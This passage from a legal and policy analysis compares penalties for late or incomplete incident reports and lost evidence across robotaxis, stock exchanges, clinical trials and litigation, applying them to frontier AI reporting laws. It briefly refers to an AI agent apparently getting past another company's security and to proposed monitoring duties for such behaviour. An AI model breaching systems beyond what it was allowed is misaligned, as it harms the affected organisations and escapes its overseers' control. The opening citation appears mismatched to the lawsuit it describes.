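British Columbia has sued OpenAI over a mass school shooting in the province, alleging that the company failed to report the shooter's violent activity on ChatGPT, according to AFP's *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack, says it endangered the public* (2026). Claims over the shooting, in the town of Tumbler Ridge, treat the alleged failure to report as negligence and seek compensation for loss, so they don't depend on a rule like SB 53's or on proof of bad faith. If employees saw the activity and honestly judged it not serious enough to report, OpenAI would still have to show that a careful company could have made the same judgement.

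In other respects negligence is harder to prove than a missed deadline, because plaintiffs must prove two things that a regulator enforcing a reporting deadline does not. The first is that OpenAI owed a duty to the people harmed, and courts are often reluctant to hold one party responsible for another's crime. The second is that a warning would probably have prevented the harm.

### How OpenAI and California responded

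OpenAI's voluntary disclosure procedure of 16 September covers misbehaviour by its models even if no one was hurt, so it would apply to an event like the Hugging Face attack. But its time limits of six and twelve business days don't apply to complex cases, so the most serious break-ins may have no fixed deadline.

The procedure also has less legal force than the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which SB 53 requires OpenAI to follow. The framework sets no deadline of its own for incident reports and commits the company only to meeting legal deadlines. So if an employee forgot to publish a case within six days, OpenAI would not breach SB 53 unless it had written that target into its framework. If OpenAI kept advertising the target and routinely missed it, the state might still have a claim under the Unfair Competition Law.

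In August OpenAI also asked California to widen SB 53. It wanted the law to require developers to monitor models during training and testing for behaviour that could get past another organisation's security and expose its confidential data, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. Under such a duty, a developer that didn't know about an incident could be in breach for failing to look for it, whatever its own framework promised. But monitoring costs money. OpenAI said its own new safeguards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", and Darren Kimura, who runs the AI control company AI Squared, told Fortune (2026) that competitors might be less able to absorb such costs.

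Governor Gavin Newsom's office defended SB 53, saying it was designed to be updated as threats change. Senator Scott Wiener said an earlier, stricter bill, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the attack. In November, the Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on how to carry out laws like SB 53, concluded that California still needs to make sure the government gets enough information about serious incidents.

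Arnold and Llerena would require reports of events that are unexpected, that reveal advanced abilities in dangerous fields or that expose a failure of safety or security. If a full report would interfere with containing an incident, the developer could send a short notice first. Their rule would almost certainly have covered the Hugging Face attack. It would also require staff to decide what counts as unexpected, which could lead to new honest mistakes. OpenAI's wording covers fewer events but would be easier to apply as a reporting trigger, since engineers can usually agree on whether an agent got past another company's security.

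## What have regulators charged when a failure to report was not shown to be deliberate?

American regulators have charged between nothing and $10 million. The robotaxi company Cruise paid three authorities a total of about $2.1 million because its crash reports left out that one of its cars had dragged a pedestrian. Intercontinental Exchange, which owns the New York Stock Exchange, paid $10 million after its staff spent four days assessing a computer intrusion without telling the Securities and Exchange Commission. Tesla filed crash reports months late, and the road-safety regulator had announced no penalty when it wrote to the company in October 2025. Clinical trial sponsors have missed the legal deadline for posting results thousands of times, but none had paid a fine for it by the end of 2024.

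None of these regulators needed to prove intent to impose a civil penalty. Only the federal prosecutors who criminally charged Cruise had to prove intent, and Cruise admitted the charge. The Cruise case is therefore a poor example of a purely accidental failure, but it shows several authorities judging the same omission by different standards.

### What Cruise left out

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian, throwing her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The car hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the crash as a side collision, and the car tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

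The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, required companies to report a crash like this within one day and send an update on the tenth day. According to NHTSA's *Consent Order*, its September 2024 settlement with Cruise, the report had to include a written description of what happened before, during and after the crash. Cruise filed its first report on 3 October and its update about a week later, and neither mentioned the dragging. Cruise first described it in a report on 3 November.

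Cruise and its owner, General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate how this happened, and Cruise (2024) filed the firm's findings with a state regulator. Cruise had left the NHTSA reports mainly to a paralegal, who told the investigators that nobody had mentioned the dragging before the first report went in. Colleagues edited the draft, changing "launching" the pedestrian to "deflecting", but none of them pointed out that it omitted the dragging.

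To prepare the update, the paralegal asked three colleagues for news about the incident, and in particular about the pedestrian. One replied "Unfortunately no", meaning that the police had sent no news of her medical condition. The paralegal thought the reply covered the whole incident and told NHTSA that there were no updates, although more than 100 Cruise employees had known about the dragging since the morning after the crash. Quinn Emanuel found no evidence that a lawyer or anyone else had checked the report.

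The lawyers were less innocent than the paralegal. Some employees believed the form covered only the collision itself. One lawyer drafted an explanation for staff to that effect, adding that NHTSA already had the full video, and a more senior lawyer approved it. Quinn Emanuel found this hard to reconcile with the form, which asked for "post-crash details". On 1 November the same lawyer still saw no need to include the dragging in the next report, because a recall notice would cover it. Cruise added it after General Motors pressed for its inclusion.

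### Did anyone at Cruise mean to hide it?

Quinn Emanuel concluded in January 2024 that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. The best evidence of good faith is that Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours of meeting the agency on 3 October. The same afternoon, it showed the video to San Francisco's police, fire and transport officials, who noticed the car's second movement and asked about it. A company planning to hide the dragging would probably not have shared the video with several agencies. Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership, bad coordination, an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, and a fixation on correcting news reports that blamed Cruise's car for the original collision.

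Some evidence suggests that the omission was deliberate. Notes from a meeting to prepare for the NHTSA briefing show that staff considered the dragging "the biggest issue", but they planned to play the video and wait for questions. The internet connection faltered, the engineer paused the video at the moment of impact and never resumed it, and nobody told NHTSA what it had missed. After a similar briefing for California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), an employee reportedly said that they had "dodged a bullet", although investigators heard this only second-hand.

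Quinn Emanuel reasoned, correctly, that relief after a meeting does not prove a plan to deceive before it. But once staff realise that a regulator has missed something important, keeping quiet is closer to a knowing failure to report than to a negligent one.

The San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency (2024) also disputed the firm's account. It objected to the use of Cruise's meeting with city officials as evidence of good faith, and urged the state not to settle based on reports that Cruise had commissioned. The investigators had interviewed 88 current and former Cruise employees and contractors but no regulators, and could not determine for certain which video the DMV had seen. They found no proof of deceit in the company's own evidence, but did not rule it out.

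### Three authorities and one omission

| Authority | State of mind it had to prove | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| California Public Utilities Commission | None | $112,500 (June 2024) |
| NHTSA | None, though it asserted that Cruise knew of the dragging | $1.5 million and two years of extra reporting (September 2024) |
| Justice Department | Intent to impede, obstruct or influence an investigation | $500,000 and a three-year deferred prosecution (November 2024) |

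The utilities commission, which licenses robotaxi services in California, first heard about the crash in a telephone call on 3 October, in which Cruise's employee did not mention the dragging. It received the full video only on 19 October. The commission's rules forbid misleading it "by an artifice or false statement". The California Public Utilities Commission's *Joint Assigned Commissioner's and Assigned Administrative Law Judge's Ruling* (2023) relied on earlier decisions under which a company can break this rule by leaving out essential facts, even if it didn't mean to mislead anyone, although the rule's wording suggests deliberate deceit. According to the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency, Cruise conceded at a hearing that its intent was irrelevant to whether it had broken the rule.

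Cruise offered to pay $75,000. The judge asked why it should not pay $112,500, which the California Public Utilities Commission calculated as $7,500 for each of the 15 days it had gone without the full facts. Cruise raised its offer, and the commission's *Monthly Activity Report* (2024) records that the presiding officer accepted the modified settlement on 20 June. The amount was therefore based on how long the commission lacked the information, regardless of why Cruise had not provided it.

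Claims Journal (2024) described $112,500 as the maximum penalty. That was the maximum under the provision the judge used, which covers holders of passenger-carrier permits. The California Public Utilities Commission had also cited a general provision that allows up to $100,000 per offence and counts each day of a continuing violation as a separate offence. If that provision applied to Cruise, the maximum for 15 days was $1.5 million.

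NHTSA did not need to prove a state of mind either, because anyone who violates its reporting order owes a civil penalty. It still asserted that Cruise knew about the dragging when it filed both reports, though not that Cruise meant to deceive it. The paralegal who wrote the first report denied knowing, so the assertion makes sense only if other employees' knowledge counts as the company's. The case settled, so no court tested that reasoning.

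The settlement also required Cruise to submit a plan for improving its crash reports, and to report every 90 days on matters such as software updates and traffic violations. Cruise had reviewed its older crash reports and added missing details to four of them, all about low-speed crashes without severe injuries. Those gaps look more like carelessness than the omission of the dragging does. The settlement covered them without a separate penalty.

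The Justice Department's case is harder to reconcile with Quinn Emanuel's findings. Prosecutors charged Cruise with giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation, and Cruise admitted the charge, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Northern District of California (*Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*). Prosecutors can revive the case if Cruise breaks the terms of their agreement within three years.

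The prosecutors' published account is very similar to Quinn Emanuel's. It includes the failed video, the incomplete report and the copy of the video that reached NHTSA the same day, and it does not name anyone who held the required intent. Prosecutors may have had evidence that Quinn Emanuel lacked, or Cruise may have accepted the charge to avoid a trial. The charge also covers more than trying to conceal the dragging, because an intent to "influence" an investigation could include wanting NHTSA to concentrate on the hit-and-run driver. Whatever the explanation, Cruise admitted to a charge that requires intent, so its case can't establish the penalty for an honest mistake.

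Cruise's criminal fine, for an offence that required intent, was a third of its civil penalty, which did not require intent. Prosecutors gave Cruise credit for investigating itself, publishing the findings and parting with the employees responsible. Unlike a civil penalty, a criminal charge is also a punishment in itself, so the fine alone understates the severity of the criminal case.

All three payments were small compared with the damage to Cruise's business. The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October 2023, accusing it of withholding information about the car's second movement, and Cruise cut 24% of its staff that December. Cruise later shut down, as NHTSA noted when it closed a separate investigation into the cars' safety. The authorities were worried about how the cars behaved as well as what Cruise had told them, so the omission cannot explain all of the damage.

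### Tesla's late crash reports

Tesla's case may be a clearer example of a failure without intent, if the company's explanation is true. In August 2025, NHTSA (2025) opened an inquiry after finding that Tesla had reported numerous crashes several months or more after they happened. Most of these reports were due within one or five days of Tesla receiving notice of the crash. Tesla filed many of them in a single batch and the others on a rolling basis. It told the agency that the delay came from a data collection problem, which it said it had fixed.

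NHTSA opened an "audit query" to check this explanation, examining the cause of the delays, their extent and Tesla's remedy, according to Carrier Management (2025). It requested information from Tesla on 25 September, in *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025), and wrote again on 10 October. At that point it had announced no finding on intent and no penalty. This is weak evidence of leniency, because NHTSA took almost a year to settle with Cruise over a single crash.

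Whether Tesla reported late depends on the kind of data fault, because the time limit starts when the company receives notice. NHTSA's reporting order defines notice broadly enough to include electronic reports from the vehicle itself, even if the company has not verified them. If crash data reached Tesla's servers and a program failed to pass them on, Tesla arguably had notice and filed late. If the data never left the cars, Tesla may not have had notice of some crashes until much later, and those reports may have been on time. An AI developer with unread logs would usually be in the first situation, because it already has the data. It would be late under NHTSA's definition, but under New York's AI law it could be late only after somebody had learned the facts.

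Filing in a batch is consistent with Tesla's explanation, since a company that repairs a fault will often find a backlog, but it is equally consistent with staff having known of the crashes and delayed reporting them. To tell which happened, NHTSA would need internal records showing when employees first saw the missing crashes, because the dates on the reports don't show this.

### Intercontinental Exchange's four days

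Regulation SCI, a 2014 SEC rule covering the computer systems of stock exchanges and other central parts of the financial markets, limits the excuses a company can give for failing to report. A company must notify the SEC immediately once responsible staff have a reasonable basis to conclude that someone has broken into a covered system, and must send a written account within 24 hours. If the intrusion had no impact or a trivial one, the company can include it in a quarterly report instead.

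In April 2021 an outside company warned Intercontinental Exchange that a previously unknown flaw in its virtual private network (VPN), which employees used to reach the corporate network remotely, might have affected it. Staff soon found malicious code on one of the VPN devices. They broke the company's own procedures by investigating for several days before telling legal and compliance officials at the subsidiaries that had to notify the SEC. After four days the company concluded that the impact was trivial. Meanwhile, SEC staff looking into reports of similar weaknesses elsewhere had contacted the company themselves.

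In May 2024 the SEC found that nine subsidiaries, including the New York Stock Exchange, had broken the notification rule and that their parent had caused the violations. It did not find that anyone had tried to keep the intrusion secret. The subsidiaries could break the rule without intending to. Negligence was enough to make the parent liable, because under American securities law a company causes another's violation if it knew or should have known that its conduct would contribute to that violation. The companies agreed to pay $10 million without admitting or denying the findings.

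The SEC did not have to show that the company's final assessment was wrong. A company is excused from giving immediate notice of a trivial intrusion only if it can determine straight away that the intrusion is trivial. If it needs four days to decide, it must notify the SEC first and then investigate.

Two of the five commissioners, Hester Peirce and Mark Uyeda, objected that the penalty was too large for a short delay in reporting a trivial event. Intercontinental Exchange similarly said that the attempted break-in had failed and had not affected the markets. Gurbir Grewal, then the SEC's enforcement director, replied in effect that reports matter in combination. If several exchanges report small intrusions on the same day, the SEC can recognise an attack on the whole market that no exchange could see by itself.

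Grewal's argument is a good reason to penalise the delay even though the intrusion was harmless, but a weaker reason for choosing $10 million. The SEC published no calculation to explain the figure. Grewal said the penalty also reflected earlier cases against several of the companies, which partly explains the amount. In 2018 the New York Stock Exchange and two affiliates paid $14 million in a case that included the first charges under the same regulation. The commissioners' objection is more persuasive if the penalty is meant to match the harm than if it is meant to make a repeat offender change its procedures.

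An AI developer that investigates an agent's break-in before deciding whether to report it would be in a similar position, but with a different reporting duty. An exchange must report an intrusion at once unless it can immediately judge it trivial, while the AI laws in California and New York require a report only if the event is a critical safety incident. Four days of honest investigation may therefore not use up any of the time allowed for reporting.

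### Missing clinical-trial results

The closest parallel to an unpublished AI evaluation is a clinical trial whose results are never published. A sponsor that publishes only its favourable trials can make a drug look safer or more effective than it is, and a developer can do the same for a model by leaving a worrying test score out of its system card. Since 2007, federal law has required sponsors of most drug and device trials, other than the earliest-stage ones, to post summary results on a public register, ClinicalTrials.gov. They must do so within a year of finishing data collection for the trial's main outcome, but can apply for more time if regulators have not yet approved the product.

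The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can seek up to $10,000 from a clinical trial sponsor for the violations in a case, plus up to $10,000 for each day they remain uncorrected after the first 30 days following the FDA's notice. Both amounts rise with inflation. As in SB 53, an honest mistake is no defence for a missing result, because the law uses the word "knowingly" only for a false certificate of compliance. But since the daily fines begin only after notice, a sponsor that forgot to post a result can avoid most of the possible penalty by posting it promptly.

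*Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre, The Lancet, 2020) checked 4,209 trials whose results were due. Sponsors had submitted results on time for 41% of them and late for another 23%, and the remaining 36% were still unreported. The median time from completion to submission was 424 days, 59 days past the one-year deadline.

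In the study, drug and device companies were more likely to report on time than universities and hospitals, and sponsors running many trials did far better than those running few. Companies have the most to gain from hiding a bad result, so if concealment were the main cause of late reporting, one would expect them to do worst. The study did not measure intent, but a more likely explanation for much of the gap is that large companies employ people to track deadlines, while a professor with one trial may not know the deadline exists. Some companies may still have hidden results, since an average cannot show why any one sponsor was late.

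Later figures are somewhat better but still poor. In 2022 the inspector general of the Department of Health and Human Services examined 72 trials funded by the National Institutes of Health, with results due in 2019 and 2020. Sponsors had met the requirements for 37, posted results late for 10 and posted nothing for 25. By 2023 sponsors had reported results for about three quarters of all due trials, according to an online tracker run by the Lancet study's research group. That figure includes late reports, so it should be compared with the earlier 64%, not the 41%.

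The FDA has mostly sent letters. In April 2021, more than 13 years after the law was passed, it sent its first formal notice of noncompliance to Acceleron Pharma, over a trial of a kidney-cancer treatment. The company then submitted its results and paid nothing. The FDA sent a handful of further notices in the next few years, but by the end of 2024 it had imposed no fines under this law.

For years the health department also told sponsors that they did not have to post results for certain trials completed before January 2017 if regulators approved the product only later. In *Seife v. HHS* (2020), a federal court in New York held that the law did require those results. Sponsors who had followed the official guidance had therefore failed to disclose through no fault of their own, and fining them would have been hard to justify.

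Fines that the FDA could have imposed but did not may still have encouraged reporting. Reporting improved while the agency was collecting no fines, and nobody knows how many sponsors would have reported without the threat. The evidence does show that a regulator can have a strict rule that makes no exception for honest failure and still leave nearly every failure unpunished.

### How far do these cases apply to frontier AI?

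In all four fields, companies could be civilly liable for honest failures to report, but regulators enforced the law very unevenly. They pursued single events at well-known companies and left thousands of missing trial results unpunished. The amounts paid are a poor guide to fault. Intercontinental Exchange paid five times as much as Cruise did in total, although nobody showed that it had meant to hide anything and Cruise admitted a charge that included intent. All the payments came from settlements, which a company may accept to end a dispute, so no court has approved any of these amounts as the right penalty for an honest failure.

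The AI laws would not allow several of these penalties. Under SB 53, California can fine a large frontier developer at most $1 million for a single missing report, less than NHTSA fined Cruise over two incomplete reports. The SEC's $10 million penalty exceeds that maximum by even more, though ten companies shared it. The utilities commission and the DMV could also threaten Cruise's permits, which probably mattered more to the company than any fine. California cannot threaten AI developers in the same way because they need no permit to operate there.

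The reporting thresholds also differ. A car company can usually tell whether a crash has happened and whether anyone was hurt, but SB 53's deception category depends on a judgement about risk. Cruise's lawyers misread a form that asked for post-crash details, which is hard to excuse. Misjudging the deception category would be more understandable, so a developer that did so would have a stronger case for a lighter penalty.

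Regulators in the older fields also had ways to detect missing or late disclosures. The DMV learned of the dragging from another agency, and the SEC was already looking into similar intrusions when it contacted Intercontinental Exchange. NHTSA could compare the date of each Tesla crash with the date of the report. Sponsors of clinical trials must register them near the start and name the main outcome in advance, which let researchers calculate that 59% of results were not reported on time.

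No comparable register exists for AI evaluations. A developer may run the same test many times with different prompts, and outsiders do not know how many times it ran the test or which run it originally meant to rely on. In the earlier example of the two biology tests, nobody outside the company would know that the second, higher score existed. California has no list of the results that are due from AI developers, so it could not calculate a figure like the Lancet study's 41% for them.

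## How do courts treat evidence that a party failed to hand over by mistake?

American courts mostly try to repair the harm that missing evidence causes, and they can do so without finding bad faith. They usually require bad faith or intent only for the harshest penalties, such as telling jurors to assume that lost data would have hurt the case of the company that lost it. In a case over a fatal crash, Tesla failed for more than a year to hand over data on its own servers. The judge did not find enough evidence that this was intentional, but still made Tesla repay what the other side had spent recovering the data.

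A lawsuit may be the only way for an outsider to find a test score that an AI developer left out of its system card.

### What each side must hand over

Discovery is the stage of a lawsuit before trial in which each side must hand over relevant evidence, including evidence that hurts its own case. It can last for years. In federal courts, Rule 26 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires each side to identify the witnesses and documents it may use to support its case, without waiting for a request, and to correct its answers if they turn out to be incomplete. To get other evidence, each side can request documents and data, send written questions, and question witnesses under oath in a deposition. A company must prepare its chosen witness on what the company as a whole knows, so the witness cannot simply answer that another department handles the matter.

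Suppose someone sues the developer whose system card left out a second, higher biology score, and asks for the results of every biology test. The developer must produce both scores, but it could honestly miss one among its many test records. The consequences depend on which rule applies.

| What went wrong | Federal rule | Is bad faith or intent required? | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A party did not disclose evidence that it now wants to use | 37(c)(1) | No | It cannot use the evidence |
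| A party disobeyed a discovery order | 37(b) | Usually only for the harshest sanctions | Anything from paying costs to losing the case |
| A party carelessly lost electronic data, which harmed the other side's case | 37(e)(1) | No | Measures that cure the harm |
| A party lost electronic data because it wanted to keep it from the other side | 37(e)(2) | Yes | Jurors may assume the data was unfavourable, or the party may lose the case |

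### Evidence that appears too late

Under Rule 37(c)(1), a party cannot use evidence that it should have disclosed unless it shows that the failure was "substantially justified" or "harmless". In *Yeti by Molly v. Deckers* (2001), a federal appeals court upheld a judge's decision to exclude an expert witness whose report arrived about a month before trial, and held that the judge did not need to find bad faith.

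A failure to disclose evidence is substantially justified if reasonable people could disagree about whether the party had to disclose it. The failure is harmless if, for instance, the party forgot to name a witness whom everyone in the case already knew about. Honesty alone does not satisfy either exception, but it may influence the judge, because many courts consider the party's explanation along with the importance of the evidence and whether a delay would solve the problem. If excluding the evidence would end a claim, the federal appeals court for the western states also requires the judge to consider whether the party acted wilfully or in bad faith.

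Exclusion works well against a party that reveals helpful evidence at the last moment, but it is useless when the missing evidence would damage that party's own case. A developer that forgot to disclose the lower, more reassuring biology score could not show it to the jury, but if it forgot the higher score, exclusion would help the company. Rule 37(c)(1) therefore lets a judge choose other sanctions, such as telling the jury about the failure, making the company pay the resulting costs or treating a disputed fact as proved.

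### Electronic data that a company has lost

Rule 37(e) applies when a party has lost electronic data that it should have kept. EDRM's *Rule 37*, an annotated copy of the rule from a legal-technology organisation, includes the notes of the committee that rewrote it in 2015. Under the rule, a judge asks the following questions:

1. Did the company have to keep the data? This duty generally begins once a lawsuit is reasonably foreseeable.
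2. Did it take reasonable steps to keep the data? If it did, the rule allows no sanction.
3. Can it restore the data or replace it from another source? If so, the judge should take no further measures.
4. Did the loss harm the other side's case? If so, the judge may order measures "no greater than necessary to cure the prejudice".
5. Did the company intend to deprive the other side of the data? Only then may the judge assume that the data was unfavourable, tell jurors to assume so, or decide the case against the company.

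Even the milder measures therefore require some carelessness. The committee accepted that perfect preservation is often impossible, and it counted the routine, honest operation of a computer system in a company's favour. But a company that expects a lawsuit may have to interrupt that routine, such as by turning off automatic deletion.

To cure the harm, a judge might let both sides tell the jury about the loss, or exclude a document that the lost data could have contradicted. The committee warned against using this power to bar a company from defending the central issue in a case, because that would be one of the harshest sanctions, imposed without a finding of intent. In a lawsuit against the car-parts retailer AutoZone, a U.S. District Court found that the company had lost evidence and harmed the plaintiff's case but had not intended to deprive the plaintiff of it. The judge sanctioned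 AutoZone under the milder part of the rule.

"Intent to deprive" is narrower than intent to delete. A manager who has old logs deleted to save storage costs acts deliberately, but not in order to keep them from an opponent, even if the manager knows the opponent wants them.

### Why negligence is no longer enough for the harshest sanctions

Before 2015, federal courts disagreed about whether negligence could justify assuming that lost data was unfavourable to the party that lost it. In *Residential Funding v. DeGeorge* (2002), a company failed to produce e-mails from backup tapes in time for trial. The federal appeals court in New York held that negligence could be enough, because each party should bear the risk of its own negligence.

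The committee rejected that approach for lost electronic data. When someone destroys evidence to keep it out of court, jurors can reasonably infer that it was damaging, because the person who destroyed it probably believed so. But forgetting to turn off automatic deletion reveals nothing about what the data contained. The data might have helped the company that lost it, and assuming otherwise could lead the jury to the wrong verdict. The committee also thought fear of severe sanctions was making companies spend too much on keeping data.

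The committee was right about what jurors can infer from carelessness, but the New York court also made a point about fairness. If a developer carelessly deletes the only record of a test, someone has to bear the resulting uncertainty, and the opponent did nothing to cause it. The milder measures put part of that burden on the developer. They may not be enough when nobody can show what the record contained, although the rule lets the judge decide which side must prove harm.

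Allman (2020), in the *Richmond Journal of Law & Technology*, found that the 2015 rule had made harsh sanctions harder to obtain. The New York appeals court confirmed in *Hoffer v. Tellone* (2025) that harsh sanctions for lost electronic evidence now require intent. The rule does not cover physical evidence, so the older negligence standard can still apply to it.

### How much a court can make a company pay

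Even when a party conceals evidence deliberately, a judge cannot make it pay whatever amount seems deserved. In *Goodyear v. Haeger* (2017), a family sued Goodyear, blaming one of the company's tyres after their motorhome swerved off the road and overturned. They repeatedly asked for the company's test results. Some months after the case settled, their lawyer learned from a newspaper article that Goodyear had disclosed further results in another lawsuit. Those results showed that the tyre became unusually hot at motorway speeds.

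The trial judge found that Goodyear had acted in bad faith and ordered it to pay $2.7 million, the family's legal costs since Goodyear's first dishonest answer. The judge relied on the court's inherent power to control its own proceedings. The Supreme Court overturned the award, holding that a court using this power through ordinary civil procedures can only compensate the other side. Goodyear therefore had to pay only the costs that the family would not have had without the misconduct. To punish a company, a court has to provide the protections of a criminal case, such as proof beyond reasonable doubt.

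A court normally needs to find bad faith before it can shift legal fees under its inherent power, but bad faith does not increase the amount. The costs that the misconduct caused can still justify a large award. If Goodyear would have settled as soon as it handed over the tests, withholding them caused all the legal costs from the time it should have done so. For an honest mistake, a judge would usually rely on Rule 37, which allows an award of the resulting costs without a finding of bad faith.

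### Why criminal courts require bad faith only for lost evidence

Criminal courts distinguish between evidence that prosecutors withheld and evidence that the police lost. In *Brady v. Maryland* (1963), John Brady admitted taking part in a robbery that ended in murder but said his companion had done the killing. Prosecutors had withheld a statement in which the companion admitted to the killing. The Supreme Court held that withholding evidence favourable to a defendant violates the right to a fair trial if the evidence is material to guilt or punishment, "irrespective of the good faith or bad faith of the prosecution". Brady was entitled to a new hearing on his sentence but not on his guilt, because the statement would not have cleared him of murder.

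Evidence is material if there is a reasonable probability that it would have changed the result. Prosecutors cannot excuse a *Brady* violation by saying they never saw the evidence. In *Kyles v. Whitley* (1995), the Court required them to find out what the police and others working on the government's side knew, so a prosecutor can violate *Brady* because a detective forgot to pass on a file.

In *Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988), police failed to refrigerate the clothing of a ten-year-old boy who had been kidnapped and sexually assaulted, and the biological evidence on it deteriorated before experts could use it to identify the attacker. Larry Youngblood, who was convicted of the crime, argued that tests on properly stored clothing might have cleared him. The Supreme Court held that losing evidence that is only "potentially useful" does not violate the right to a fair trial unless the police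 acted in bad faith.

The purpose of the remedy explains much of the difference. A judge can read a withheld statement, decide whether it would have mattered and order a new trial at which the jury hears it. A new trial could not restore the evidence on the boy's clothing, so the court might have had to end the prosecution, even though a test could just as easily have confirmed that Youngblood was guilty. The majority also reasoned that if the police destroy evidence in bad faith, their conduct suggests that it could have helped the defendant. The committee that rewrote Rule 37(e) applied the same reasoning to companies.

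Losing evidence through honest carelessness does not show that the evidence was unimportant. In dissent, Justice Harry Blackmun argued that a trial can be just as unfair whether or not the police lost the evidence honestly. Justice John Paul Stevens agreed with the result but thought that some losses could make a trial fundamentally unfair even without bad faith. Later events support both justices. In 2000, a newer DNA test on surviving evidence showed that Youngblood was innocent, and the DNA was later matched to another man.

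Bad faith is also very hard to prove. In 2008 the law professor Norman Bay reported that courts had found it in only a handful of the many published cases citing *Youngblood*. Several states give defendants more protection under their own constitutions. In *State v. Ferguson* (1999), for example, Tennessee's highest court told judges to weigh how negligent the state had been, how important the lost evidence was and how strong the remaining evidence was. That seems fairer than the *Youngblood* rule, because a judge can respond to a serious but accidental loss without dismissing every case with missing evidence.

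### Tesla's missing crash data

*Benavides v. Tesla* shows how a civil court can act without resolving a dispute about intent. On 25 April 2019, a Tesla Model S using the company's Autopilot driver-assistance system drove through an intersection in Key Largo, Florida. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Just afterward, the car sent Tesla a package of data, called a "snapshot", showing what its systems had detected.

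The plaintiffs began asking for the crash data in May 2023, according to the U.S. District Court for the Southern District of Florida's *Sealed Order on Motion for Rule 37 Sanctions* (2025). Tesla said that it searched its servers using the ID numbers of the car's computer and the trip, found no snapshot of the data and concluded that the car had never sent one. In 2024 the plaintiffs obtained the computer from the Florida Highway Patrol. Thadani and Siddiqui report in *Tesla said it didn’t have key data in a fatal crash* that a hacker working with the plaintiffs took only minutes to find the key data on it and confirmation that Tesla had received the data. Tesla then acknowledged that the snapshot had been on its servers all along.

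Tesla called its failure a reasonable mistake or, at worst, a negligent oversight. The plaintiffs argued that someone at Tesla had tried to delete the data and that the company had misled the police. A software engineer on the Autopilot team testified that someone at Tesla had probably taken "affirmative action to delete" the copy in the company's central database. That testimony suggests that the deletion was deliberate, but it does not show that the person wanted to keep the data out of a lawsuit.

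The plaintiffs asked Judge Beth Bloom to declare that Tesla had lost the case, or at least to treat Autopilot as defective. Under the precedents her order cites, a judge cannot impose a default judgment (defeat without a trial) for "simple negligence, misunderstanding, or inability to comply". Bloom found insufficient evidence of intent. She granted the motion only in part and ordered Tesla to reimburse the cost of retrieving the data. The remedy sensibly matched the harm, since the plaintiffs had recovered the snapshot well before trial and their main remaining loss was the expense.

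The missing data may have cost Tesla much more at trial. In August 2025 the jury found the company 33% responsible for the crash and awarded $243 million against it, including $200 million in punitive damages. Jurors had heard about the dispute over the data, and a person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that it probably had a "significant impact on the verdict". Fortune (2025) reports that Tesla later argued that evidence suggesting it had hidden or lost data was irrelevant and had misled the jury. Nobody can tell how much of the award reflects the dispute, because the jury also had evidence about Autopilot itself.

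Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, according to Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026). Tesla's appeal was still pending in July, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) recorded a brief supporting the company.

In a separate case, a Florida state judge did find that Tesla had acted wilfully. The families of Nicholas Garcia and Jazmin Alcala, who died in a 2021 crash, had asked for internal reports on the company's vehicle tests. Tesla's lawyers wrote in June 2025 that they had not located any "test incident reports", but the company had thousands of pages of them. Four days before a hearing, Tesla produced about 123,000 pages of test documents without the file names needed to search them easily. Electrek's *Judge sanctions Tesla for ‘willful’ and ‘deliberate’ violations in fatal crash lawsuit*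 reports that the judge called Tesla's claim about the missing reports "not credible". CleanTechnica (2025) quotes the order's finding of "deliberate disregard" for two earlier discovery orders.

Yet the immediate sanction in October 2025 was again financial. Tesla had to pay the plaintiffs' legal fees and costs related to the misconduct. The judge warned that further violations could lead the court to strike out Tesla's defences, so the finding of wilfulness mattered mostly for any later sanctions.

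### Erased searches and deleted chats at OpenAI

The New York Times sued OpenAI in December 2023, alleging that the company had copied its articles to train AI models, and other publishers brought similar cases. OpenAI let the publishers' lawyers search its training data on computers it controlled. In November 2024, OpenAI's engineers erased programs and search results that the publishers had stored on one of those computers. The lawyers had by then spent more than 150 hours searching the data, according to The Verge's *OpenAI accidentally erases potential evidence in training data lawsuit* (2024). They told the court they had no reason to believe the erasure was intentional. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the original folder structure and file names. It blamed a change to the computer's settings that the publishers had requested.

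The engineers had erased the results of the publishers' searches, not the training data itself. The publishers could repeat the searches, so Rule 37(e) would probably not allow sanctions for lost data. If OpenAI was responsible for the error, the obvious remedy would be to make it pay for the repeated work.

A larger dispute concerns ChatGPT conversations, which the publishers want to check for copied articles. In May 2025 Magistrate Judge Ona Wang ordered OpenAI to keep conversations that it would otherwise delete. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Fails To Pare Back Order To Preserve User Data* (2025) reports that Judge Sidney Stein left that order in place in June. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Must Turn Over 20 Million ChatGPT Logs, Judge Affirms* (2026), Stein also upheld an order in January 2026 to hand over a sample of 20 million anonymised conversations.

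In July the News Plaintiffs (2026), a group that includes The New York Times and the New York Daily News, asked for sanctions. They allege that OpenAI kept deleting conversations after Wang's order, including more than a million chosen for the sample, which it then had to replace. OpenAI replaced another 731,402 because of what it called a processing error. The plaintiffs say the changes left too few conversations in which ChatGPT had looked up news articles online. They also say that testimony by an OpenAI witness, much of it redacted, shows that the company considered complying with the order, decided it would be hard and took no steps.

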